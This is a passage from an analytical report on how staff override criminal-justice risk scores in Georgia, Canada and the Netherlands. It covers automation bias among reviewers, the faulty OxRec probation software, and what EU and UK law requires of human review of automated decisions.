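The evidence most favourable to staff comes from the US state of Georgia, where parole officers receive a risk score from 1 to 10 and a recommended level of supervision: standard for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialised for 9 and 10. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a boundary between levels. Officers overrode the recommendation for 26% of them.

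Officers probably lowered supervision more often than they raised it, but the paper's figures conflict. One table lists 1,254 upward and 941 downward overrides, while the detailed breakdown in another adds up to the reverse. The averages for the whole sample are consistent only with 1,254 downward overrides.

People whom officers moved to a higher supervision level than recommended were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years than similar people who stayed at the recommended level. Moving people to a lower level made no clear difference. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers can identify who will benefit from closer supervision, and can save resources by supervising others less without increasing crime.

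The second conclusion is easier to accept than the first. Assamidanov and Powell rely partly on the random assignment of parolees to officers, but each officer still chose whose scores to override. The researchers argue that this choice should make the benefit look smaller than it is, because officers picked people with violent records whom they expected to reoffend. But these people were also older on average and had fewer past arrests for felonies, drugs and property crime, and such people are usually less likely to be arrested again. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

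Even if closer supervision reduced arrests, that would not show that the officers chose especially well, because the supervision might have helped anyone with a similar score. To test the officers' judgement, researchers would need to compare the people officers picked with people picked at random for the same extra supervision.

### Security levels in Canadian prisons

The Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022) covers the security placement of new federal prisoners. The prison service uses a tool called the Custody Rating Scale to recommend minimum, medium or maximum security for each one. Prisoners who start at minimum security are more likely to get parole when they first become eligible.

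The auditors examined admissions from April 2018 to December 2021 and found that staff had overridden 30% of the recommendations. Almost half of the overrides were upward, so slightly more than half were downward. The pattern was very different for Indigenous prisoners:

| Override | Indigenous | Non-Indigenous |
|---|---|---|
| Women moved up from minimum security | 53% | 27% |
| Men moved up from minimum security | 46% | 33% |
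| Prisoners moved down from medium security | 10% | 19% |

Among women whom the scale recommended for minimum security, 47% of Indigenous women kept that level, compared with 73% of non-Indigenous women. The audit did not test whether the overrides predicted escapes or violence, so it cannot show how many were justified. Under their own rules, staff were supposed to consider whether a culturally appropriate option, such as working with an Elder or a place in a healing lodge, could reduce an Indigenous prisoner's risk. The auditors selected 20 files in which staff had raised the level and found no sign in any of them that staff had considered such options.

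Each override needed a manager's approval. If managers approved these 20, their approval did not ensure that staff followed the policy. The service also did not monitor whether staff properly considered Indigenous prisoners' histories. Near the end of the audit, it began requiring more oversight by senior managers when staff overrode security levels for Indigenous prisoners.

When staff overrode the scale for Black prisoners, they usually lowered the recommended security level. Yet 15% of Black men started at maximum security, compared with 6% of white men. The scale may therefore have caused much of that gap. It gives extra weight to age, and Black prisoners are younger on average when they arrive. The service had never checked whether the scale worked for Black prisoners, and had not validated it for anyone since 2012. Ending overrides would probably help the Indigenous prisoners whom staff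 now move to higher security, but harm the Black prisoners whom they move to lower security.

The prison service agreed to have outside experts review the scale and to monitor overrides and the reasons for them. In February 2023 the Auditor General told Parliament's Standing Committee on Public Accounts that the service had failed to remove barriers that persistently disadvantaged some groups (Hogan, 2023, *Systemic Barriers*). The committee's own report, also titled *Systemic Barriers*, repeats the finding about the missing validation. It is unclear whether the gap in overrides has narrowed since.

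### Why overrides usually go upward

Like the judges who feared news stories about people they had released, officers have more reason to worry about being too lenient than too strict. People notice when someone under light supervision commits a crime, but no record shows when closer supervision was unnecessary.

The cost rule from the section on thresholds shows how this could affect a decision. If failing to act is four times as bad as acting wrongly, an officer should act when the risk is above 20%. If the officer feels only a quarter of the harm from an unnecessary restriction but all of the harm from a missed offence, the officer's own threshold falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4), or about 6%.

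Some officers described this motive to Riley. One, who recommended detention for people charged with rape even when the tool recommended release, said, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me". The officer feared that pretrial services would be blamed if a released defendant attacked someone else. Prosecutors had blamed officers at one agency for its tool's recommendations, so the agency added a disclaimer to every report saying that the recommendations were automatic and did not reflect staff views.

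Fear of blame cannot be the whole explanation, because in some places most overrides go downward:

| Setting | Share overridden | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| US federal supervision | 10.6% | 99% upward |
| Ontario, 2021 study | 15.4% | 94% upward |
| Quebec, young people | 32.5% | 93% upward |
| Canadian adults, Guay and Parent | 6.5% | 61% downward |
| Georgia parole, scores near a boundary | 26% | Probably 57% downward |
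| Canadian federal prisons | 30% | Slightly more than half downward |

The number of people staff can move in each direction may be one reason for the difference, but it explains little of the US federal result. Nobody can move up from the highest level, and about 70% of people under federal supervision started in the lowest two. Even so, officers raised the level for about 15% of low-risk people and lowered it for only 33 of roughly 22,000 high-risk people.

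Staff in Canadian prisons may worry less about blame because a prisoner they move to a lower security level is still in custody. In Georgia, lighter supervision also saves officers work. These explanations are plausible, but none of the studies tested them.

Officers may also raise a person's risk level for reasons unrelated to blame, to deal with a problem the rating isn't meant to measure. One officer told Riley that a homeless person who used heroin every day would probably die or be rearrested if released. The tool predicts missed court dates and arrests, not danger to the defendant. Some federal officers raised a person's level because a court had ordered electronic monitoring, which takes more staff time.

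### How many overrides involve a "broken leg"

The best-known argument for overrides comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, writing in the 1950s. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes most weeks. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The argument applies when staff know a fact that the formula leaves out and that outweighs everything in it. Orton and colleagues give the example of a woman with a high score who is physically incapacitated.

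Few federal overrides seem to meet this description. Policy overrides, which make up 52% of the total, depend on categories that officials know in advance and could add to the formula. Cohen and colleagues classified the reasons officers gave for professional overrides in 11,502 cases. Drug or alcohol problems were the most common reason, at 25%. More than half of the reasons concerned facts the PCRA already scores, including drug use, criminal history and employment, so an officer who raises someone's level for one of these reasons counts the same fact twice.

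Mental health, violence and sexual offending accounted for another 36% of professional overrides. Some of these cases might have involved a decisive fact, such as a recent threat against a named person. If all of them did, such facts would explain about 17% of all federal overrides (36% of the 48% that were professional). The true share is probably much lower, because a diagnosis or an old conviction rarely settles whether someone will reoffend. The estimate is rough because officers could give several reasons for one override and a few unusual facts may not fit these categories.

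The direction of the overrides also suggests that "broken legs", decisive facts that the score misses, are rare. Paralysis or a terminal illness can make most crimes nearly impossible, but few facts make a crime nearly certain. If officers were mainly responding to such facts, they would lower high scores much more often than they do.

Research from Quebec supports the same conclusion. Parent and colleagues found that staff were more likely to raise the risk level of young people with more serious problems in their criminal history, friendships and attitudes, all of which the tool had already counted. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2023) examined 15,744 adults and found that overrides were rare and concentrated among people with a few combinations of characteristics. A true "broken leg", an unusual fact that justifies an override, is hard to predict from a person's file,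 but researchers could add a regular pattern to the formula and test whether it improves accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues still advise against banning overrides, because officers might supervise people more closely than their level requires or change the inputs to get the level they want. They report that developers of risk tools have suggested limiting overrides to 10% of assessments, or even 2% to 3%. The lower limit would be enough for "broken leg" cases in the federal system, where an officer knows a decisive fact that the tool misses, since a generous estimate puts these at about 1.8% of all cases. But Virginia's officers found ways around a 15% limit, and a stricter one would give staff more reason to do the same.

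## When reviewers fail to catch errors

Most of the staff overrides described so far made predictions less accurate, which is a reason to follow scores more often. But someone who gets used to following scores may follow one that is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two kinds of mistake it can cause. A probation officer might overlook a man's threats against his former partner because his score is low and the software shows no warning. Or the officer might recommend custody because of a high score, although the file shows that the score counts another man's convictions.

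Green cites a study of London police officers who checked matches suggested by live facial recognition cameras. The officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

### Telling justified reliance from automation bias

An officer who follows an accurate tool in nearly every case may be using it well. A low rate of disagreement can therefore mean that the tool is good or that officers barely look at its output. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 scores, of which 100 are wrong, and each departs from the tool 50 times. The first officer departs only from wrong scores, while the second picks cases at random. If departing from a wrong score always corrects it, and departing from a right one always creates a mistake, the results are:

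| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores corrected | 50 | 5 |
| Right scores replaced by wrong ratings | 0 | 45 |
| Mistakes remaining | 50 | 140 |

Both officers agree with the tool 95% of the time. Without review there would be 100 mistakes, and the second officer's review results in more than that.

To find out whether staff reject wrong scores more often than right ones, an agency could give them test cases with known errors or, after finding a fault, check how they handled the affected scores. It could also ask staff to record their own rating before they see the score, which would show when the score changes their minds.

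Another method is to withhold the score in some cases, as Dane County did in its bail trial, and see how often people reach the same result without it.

### Swapped formulas in Dutch probation

The three organisations that run probation in the Netherlands started using a tool called OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism) in 2018. In 2023 and 2024 they used it more than 43,500 times a year. A probation officer answers 13 questions about things such as a person's age, previous violence, work, income and drug misuse. The software calculates the chance of any reoffending and of violent reoffending, and assigns a low, medium or high band to each. The officer then gives a final rating and writes a report for the prosecutor or the court. This report can influence a sentence or a decision on early release.

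The Dutch justice inspectorate examined the source code and found that the software had swapped the formulas for people who had been detained and people who had not (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ["Risky use of algorithms"]). As a result, the software underestimated the risk for people who had been detained and overestimated it for the others.

The Inspectorate found two more programming faults. The software gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 when predicting any reoffending. It also treated people detained for less than six months as if they had not been detained, but because of the swap, it accidentally applied the right formula to them.

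The service had also left out two facts that the original tool used. To avoid treating people differently by ethnicity, it gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original research had one. It treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so scores were too low for people with conditions such as psychosis.

To estimate the combined effect, the Inspectorate ran all 2.9 million or so possible combinations of answers through the correct calculation and the faulty one:

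| Band from the faulty calculation | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For any reoffending, scores that were too low were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and scores that were too high were off by an average of 6.2. Some errors exceeded 15 points. Errors for violent reoffending averaged one point or less, because the two formulas differ less for that outcome.

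The software gave the wrong band for any reoffending in about 21% of the simulated combinations. The simulation counted rare combinations as heavily as common ones, so the share of real recommendations affected could be higher or lower. Three-quarters of the simulated scores for any reoffending were too low, but if most people on the caseload had never been detained, scores that were too high may have been more common in practice.

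Suppose Lee were on probation in the Netherlands, had never been detained and should have scored 27% for any reoffending. An error of average size would raise his score to 33% and move him from the low band to the medium band. His officer could read the whole file without noticing the error, because 33% is plausible for a young man with four previous sanctions who misuses alcohol. To find it, someone would have to recalculate the score or compare many people's scores with whether they later reoffended.

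The missing mental illness question is different, because an officer who knows it is missing can allow for that in an individual case. But the Inspectorate found that staff did not learn enough about how OxRec works to judge when it was less reliable.

### How probation staff learned to treat the score

Official training material told staff that OxRec only supplements their judgement and that they could depart from it if they gave reasons. But a training podcast told officers that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. An officer who believes that has little reason to depart from any score. OxRec itself had limited accuracy in the Netherlands, with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 in the original Swedish research.

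The podcast also covered cases where OxRec rates someone low risk but the officer thinks medium. It suggested checking whether the percentage was only a point or two from the medium band, and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly. A gap that small meant very little, because the faults typically moved scores for any reoffending by about five or six points.

The design of the software may also have influenced officers' ratings. They filled in OxRec as the last step of the assessment and had to give their final rating immediately after seeing the result. The Inspectorate saw a risk of anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first figure they see. The software also copied the result into the report, but did not show officers which answers had contributed most to it.

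The Inspectorate interviewed five probation officers. Some said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, that it meant they had to think and explain less, or that it sometimes settled doubtful cases. Others said they still had to justify their rating in full and could depart from the score. Five interviews are too few to show which attitude was more common.

Officers' final ratings matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. The figure was 82.1% for three other tools, used for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, in which the Inspectorate found no programming faults. The two figures are not strictly comparable because they cover different people and offences. Still, the agreement rates alone would have given no reason to suspect that OxRec was faulty.

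The 78% also does not prove automation bias. Officers considered many of the same facts that OxRec uses, and both ratings had only three bands, so they would often have matched anyway. An earlier VU Amsterdam study, cited by the Inspectorate, found that the OxRec score and criminal history influenced officers' final ratings most, and that OxRec was the strongest factor for violent reoffending. This is consistent with heavy reliance on the tool, but it could also arise if officers gave weight to the same facts that OxRec does.

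### Why nobody noticed for seven years

If officers disagreed with OxRec in 22% of cases, they did so more than 9,500 times a year. Yet the faults remained in the software from 2018 until the Inspectorate examined it in 2025. An officer who disagrees with a score must explain why it does not fit the person. This encourages the officer to look for something unusual about that person, when the score may be wrong because of a fault that affects thousands of people.

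The disagreements might have revealed the swap if someone had studied them together. Officers with sound judgement would have tended to rate detained people above their scores and other people below theirs. A manager who saw that pattern would have had good reason to check the formulas.

Officers also had little chance to learn from results, because they often do not find out whether a person reoffends. The service could have compared scores with later offending, but it did not validate the tool again after introducing it. It also ran too few software tests to catch the faults. No single person or body was responsible for the tools, and knowledge about them was spread across the three organisations.

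Outside criticism did not lead to a thorough check either. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that one of OxRec's inputs, a score for the person's neighbourhood, could lead to ethnic profiling. The service replied that ethnicity was not one of the tool's inputs, but the service did not measure discrimination. The Inspectorate considers both the neighbourhood score and income likely proxies for race or nationality.

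Meanwhile, judges were receiving the scores. The Inspectorate found 97 published judgments that referred to OxRec. All of them referred to its prediction of any reoffending, for which the errors were larger. The Netherlands publishes only some of its judgments, so the total is probably higher.

### The "mirror" defence and the pause

The Inspectorate told the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025, and they corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. They paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid explained the decision the same day in a letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Officers would continue to assess risk without the tool, and colleagues would check their work. The organisations planned to bring OxRec back after improving it, and kept using the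 tools for sexual offences.

In its defence, the service says that professionals make the decision and that the algorithms act only as a "mirror" for their judgement. Its entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, says there is "always meaningful human intervention". The entry, last changed four days after the pause began, also says that a new validation is under way and that research commissioned by the service found that staff work with the tool as intended.

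The service is right that officers could and did disagree with the score. But comparing their own judgement with the score helps only if the score is accurate. An officer who correctly rates Lee as low risk and then sees "medium" may wrongly raise the rating.

The Dutch ministry regrets the faults but says nobody can now establish whether they changed officers' advice, because in its view a human judgement cannot be reconstructed afterwards. In February 2026 the MP Coenradie asked whether there were known cases of people punished too harshly because of an algorithm. The state secretary, Van Bruggen, answered no in March and referred to the ministry's letter (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). If nobody can reconstruct the officers' judgements, the absence of known cases is weak evidence that the faults did no harm.

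The ministry is probably right about individual cases, but researchers could estimate the average effect. When the service corrected the formulas in autumn 2025, scores for people who had never been detained should have fallen suddenly. If officers' ratings of similar people fell at the same time, the officers had been following the scores. If the answers to the 13 questions are still on file, researchers could also recalculate old scores and test whether officers disagreed with the band more often when it was wrong. The ministry expected to update parliament in autumn 2026 on the improvements.

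### What experiments show about catching errors

Ben Green and a colleague, Chen, have run laboratory experiments on how people use algorithmic predictions. According to Green's summary of their results and those of similar studies, advice from an algorithm can make people's predictions more accurate, but people are bad at judging how reliable a particular prediction is and typically depart from the advice in the wrong cases. Participants in Green and Chen's experiments also showed racial bias in how they used the advice.

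In these and related experiments, explaining a prediction did not help people use it better, and in some studies it increased their trust even in wrong recommendations. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it. A more promising method, which Green and Chen also tested, is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

Seeing a risk score can also lead people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, as judges, law students and members of the public did in simulated bail and sentencing decisions. A judge could therefore check a score carefully, find it correct and still pay less attention to what the offence deserves.

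These experiments let researchers control what people see, but simulated decisions lack much of the information and responsibility of a real case. Evidence from real decisions is more mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a tool that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use when deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Staff rejected its scores more often when the scores were wrong, and so avoided many of its errors.

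This pattern distinguishes careful review from automation bias. It shows that experienced staff can sometimes catch errors, but not that they catch most of them or that staff elsewhere would do as well. Pennsylvania's child welfare staff may have had details of the reported abuse that conflicted with a wrong score, whereas a Dutch probation officer would usually have had no such information to suggest that a score was six points too high.

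### Green's argument that review can legitimise a bad tool

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. The argument against relying on them can be set out in four steps:

1. Many government algorithms make errors, treat groups unfairly or ignore individual circumstances. These faults are reasons not to use them.
2. Policymakers answer such concerns by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm, and treat its use as acceptable on that condition.
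3. People cannot reliably correct the faults.
4. The requirement therefore reassures the public and officials without solving the problem, and lets agencies adopt tools they should have improved or rejected.

Green's main example is Eric Loomis, whose Wisconsin judge saw his COMPAS scores before sentencing him. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court accepted that the tool might be inaccurate or biased, but allowed its use as long as judges received written warnings and exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so if the court did not trust COMPAS to affect a sentence, it should have kept the scores out of the courtroom.

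The third step is the easiest to challenge. The Pennsylvania study suggests that staff can correct some errors, and the Dane County judge made fewer mistakes than the PSA. Green accepts that better design can bring some improvement, but doubts that it can bring enough. Agencies adopt algorithms expecting them to predict better than people, then ask the same people to check the predictions. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one unaided.

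The fourth step also depends on what would have happened without the oversight requirement. If an agency would have used the same faulty tool anyway, adding a reviewer did not legitimise it and may have prevented a few mistakes. Green's conclusion holds only if the promise of review made someone less careful about approving or testing the tool.

The OxRec case is strong evidence that people reviewing individual cases can miss a serious fault, but weaker evidence that human oversight led officials to accept the tool. The service did emphasise human judgement when it defended OxRec, although in 2020 it answered the concern about ethnic profiling mainly by pointing to the tool's inputs. The Inspectorate found that the faults lasted so long because of poor management and testing. Nobody knows whether the service would have tested the software more thoroughly if OxRec had made the final decision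 alone.

Green also argues that oversight shifts blame from the leaders who choose a tool to the staff who use it. This did not happen after the Dutch inspection. The Inspectorate criticised the organisations' management, and the ministry said one reason for the pause was that probation officers should not have to answer for their use of OxRec.

### The case for vetting tools before use

Green concludes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would first publish evidence that the tool suits the decision, that its predictions are accurate and fair, and that staff can oversee it effectively. Testing staff oversight requires experiments with people using the tool, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. If a tool is untrustworthy and the decision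 needs a lot of individual discretion, people should decide without it.

Tatiana Cutts makes a related argument in a chapter of *Money, Power, and AI*, edited by Bednarz and Zalnieriute. If a tool predicts better than people and distributes its errors fairly, staff should follow its predictions consistently. If it does worse than people, the agency should not use it until it is fixed. Letting staff correct predictions one at a time does not help in either case.

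This argument is persuasive when a fault affects many people, as the swapped formulas did, and less so when a tool works well on average but misses a fact that an officer can see. A person with psychosis had an OxRec score that was too low, and an informed officer could have allowed for that while the service repaired the tool. Under Cutts's rule, the agency would fix the problem for everyone, which is better in the long run but does not help people whose reports are due before the repair.

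Cutts adds a stricter condition: predictions about what people will do should be used to impose burdens only if they rest solely on a person's own past actions and the person had a fair chance to learn what the consequences could be. OxRec would not meet this condition even if its software worked perfectly, because it uses neighbourhood. Almost every other tool described so far would also fail, since most of them count age. Someone who thinks accurate prediction can justify using such facts will reject the condition, which provides one of the strongest reasons for keeping these tools out of sentencing.

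The OxRec case also shows that vetting can miss faults. Before the service adopted the tool, its developers tested it on records of 15,401 Dutch people, found that it greatly overestimated reoffending, and lowered the predictions to match the Dutch rate. Individual officers would have struggled to detect this problem, which supports testing before use. But the software that went into use was still faulty. To catch the swap, someone needed to enter a few known cases into the installed program and compare its answers with those from the published formula.

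## What the law requires of human review

Most laws on automated decisions specify whether a person must receive the score and what that person must be able to do. They do not require the kind of test that would have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas.

These laws differ mainly in what triggers them. Data protection laws restrict solely automated decisions, which are those made without meaningful human involvement. Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends on what a tool is for, so it can apply even when a person makes every decision.

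### When a score counts as a decision

The EU has two data protection regimes. The Law Enforcement Directive covers authorities such as police forces and prisons when they handle personal data to prevent crime or carry out criminal penalties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most other uses, such as a housing charity's decision on whether to help someone leaving prison. A probation body could fall under either, depending on its legal status and what it does with the data.

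Article 11 of the directive, *Automated individual decision-making*, requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state can make an exception by law, but that law must protect the person's rights, including at least the right to obtain human intervention from the authority.

Article 11 would rule out an EU copy of Louisiana's parole rule, which bars prisoners from a parole hearing whenever software rates them above low risk. The copied law would authorise the decision, but it would lack the one safeguard that Article 11 always requires, because Louisiana's Act gives no one the power to review an individual case.

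Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a similar right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

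In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for an agency to avoid both articles by having a computer produce a score and a person announce the result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave the bank a poor score for that person. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

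The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant could not use these rights against SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the bank might be unable to explain it.

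The judgment concerns lending and the GDPR, but Article 11 of the directive has similar wording, so a court could well apply the same reasoning to a risk score in a prison. It would then have to decide how much reliance on the score is too much. The OxRec and Dane County figures show that a high rate of agreement between staff and the score would not settle this, so a prisoner's lawyer would need evidence of what staff would have decided without it.

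European data protection authorities say in their GDPR guidelines, revised in 2018, that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An official who approves every output without looking at the file would fail this test, as would one who reads the file carefully but cannot depart from the score.

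Both articles are in force. A person can complain to the national data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation. That authority cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial role, so a defendant who objects to how a judge used a score normally has to appeal.

The EU is renegotiating parts of the GDPR. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 therefore continues to apply.

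### Which justice tools the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. Since February 2025, it has banned using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality.

This ban does not generally reach tools for people whom a court has already convicted. The examples in the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* guidance explain that a conviction, or detention on suspicion of a particular offence, is a verifiable fact linking the person to criminal activity. The Commission therefore treats such tools as high-risk rather than prohibited. Its examples cover most of the stages at which Lee might meet a score:

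- a police tool that estimates the reoffending risk of young suspects in detention
- a tool that helps probation officers with assessments for parole or conditional release
- a prison tool that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal record, violence in custody or socio-economic data
- a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending for a criminal court

In the police example, the AI Act treats the tool as high-risk even though officials weigh the score alongside other information and make the final decision. An agency therefore cannot avoid its duties under the Act by pointing to a human decision-maker, although it might avoid duties under data protection law that way.

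The Act exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory work, unless they profile people. Software that checks whether a probation officer has filled in every box on a risk form is exempt, as is software that sorts old convictions and reports into a case file, but software that turns the same information into a score is not.

The Act also lists AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of a program that drafts judgments. It treats a program that only sorts incoming claims by type as exempt, but not if the program also recommends which claims are admissible, even if court staff review the recommendations later.

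These examples show how the European Commission reads the Act, but only courts can give binding interpretations of it. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* came out in May 2026, and no final version appears to have followed.

The Act applies only if a tool also counts as AI, which depends on whether it infers from its inputs how to produce an output, such as a prediction. A machine-learning model clearly does. A fixed sum of weights, like the invented tool that scored Lee at 40%, is harder to classify because analysts learned the weights from data, but the installed program only adds them up. Commission guidance from February 2025 places some uses of logistic regression outside the definition, so the owner of a simple tool could argue that the Act does not apply.

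### What a reviewer must be able to do under the AI Act

The company or agency that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people assigned to oversee it must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
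- stay aware of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely

Dutch probation officers could override OxRec, but they knew too little about how it worked to understand its limits or interpret its scores properly. Even full compliance with Article 14 might not have exposed the swapped formulas, because no single case looked wrong.

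The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has separate duties that are more relevant to a fault of that kind. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, as originally adopted, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that normal use creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the regulator. A public authority must also check that the system is registered in an EU database before using it.

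Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. Six months would be short for a prison or probation service. The OxRec faults lasted about seven years, and recalculating the affected scores would require records from the whole period.

Neither article requires a reviewer to spend a minimum amount of time on a case, form an opinion before seeing the score or explain why they agreed with it. The legal duty is to give a suitable person the means to depart from an output, and the organisation mostly decides how that person uses them.

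### Why the duties do not apply yet

The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for tools of this kind, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. An article from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on how providers manage quality.

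Tools already in use by December 2027 get longer:

| Situation | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| A new design that first goes into use in January 2028 | Immediately |
| A design in use before 2 December 2027 that changes significantly in 2028 | From the change |
| A design in use before 2 December 2027 that stays the same, used by a public authority | By 2 August 2030 |

The delay depends on when anyone in the EU first lawfully marketed or used that type and model, so a prison that first acquires an unchanged older tool in 2029 could still qualify. If OxRec counts as AI, is back in use before December 2027 and does not change significantly in design after that, Dutch probation may have until August 2030 to comply.

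Once the duties apply, regulators as independent as data protection authorities will enforce them for law enforcement and justice tools, without interfering in judges' work. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether it can fine its public bodies. People will be able to complain to the regulator. Article 86 of the Act also entitles someone affected by a decision to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in it. That right depends on the high-risk classification, so a prisoner probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

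### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK has moved towards allowing automated decisions with safeguards. Until 5 February 2026, the law-enforcement rule headed *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* (2018) barred significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless the law required or authorised them. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* then replaced that rule and the UK version of Article 22, though the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox of the law firm TLT describes the change to the general rules as a move from a ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

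Prisons and probation mostly come under the law-enforcement version of the rules on automated decisions, now in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". It is significant if it has an adverse legal effect on the person or a similarly significant adverse effect. The general version, for organisations outside law enforcement, also covers legal effects that are not adverse.

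The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling includes using personal data to predict behaviour, so a risk score is a clear example. The more a decision depends on the score, the weaker the claim that the official who signed it was meaningfully involved. This resembles the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, which UK courts may consider but do not have to follow because it came after Brexit.

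If a prison officer reads Lee's file, talks to him and considers whether his record in custody supports the recommendation before confirming a stricter security category, that is clearly meaningful involvement. An officer who confirms 60 recommendations in an hour without opening any of the files is probably not meaningfully involved, even though the officer's name is on each decision. Most real cases will fall between these two, and the Act sets no minimum for how much time the officer must spend or how much evidence they must consider.

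Probation's allocation software assigns enhanced or normal resources automatically, so the dispute would be over the other half of the test, whether the decision has a significant adverse effect on Lee. Officials could argue that it doesn't, because it is a staffing decision. Lee could reply that enhanced resources bring closer supervision, and therefore more chances to be sent back to prison for breaking a condition. His argument would be stronger if he could show that the result had changed how officers treated him.

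If a decision is both significant and solely automated, the agency must have four safeguards in place. It must:

- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations about it
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest the decision

An agency can withhold these safeguards where necessary for certain reasons, such as to avoid prejudicing a criminal investigation or the execution of a sentence. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This is the only part of the UK scheme that guarantees human review without the prisoner having to request it, though the prisoner may never know about the decision.

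If a significant decision relies even partly on sensitive data, which includes data about health, race and sexual orientation, an agency may automate it only if the law requires or authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed to the use of all the data behind it. Criminal convictions are not on the list of sensitive data, so a score based on age and previous sanctions could avoid this restriction. The restriction would apply to a score that counts a diagnosis of psychosis. Alcohol misuse might also count as health data, depending on how the agency records and uses it.

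Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement if both Houses of Parliament approve. They could use this power to set demanding minimum standards for review, or to declare that a brief check is enough.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforces these rules, except against courts and judges acting judicially. A person can also ask a court for an order or compensation. Official guidance has not kept up with the law. The ICO began consulting on new general guidance on 31 March 2026, but its guide for law-enforcement bodies, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, still described the old ban and carried a notice that it was under review.

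### The rule against rigid policies

English public law limited rigid reliance on cut-offs long before risk scores existed. If Parliament gives an authority discretion, the authority may adopt a policy for using it, but may not apply that policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases. Lawyers call such rigid application fettering discretion.

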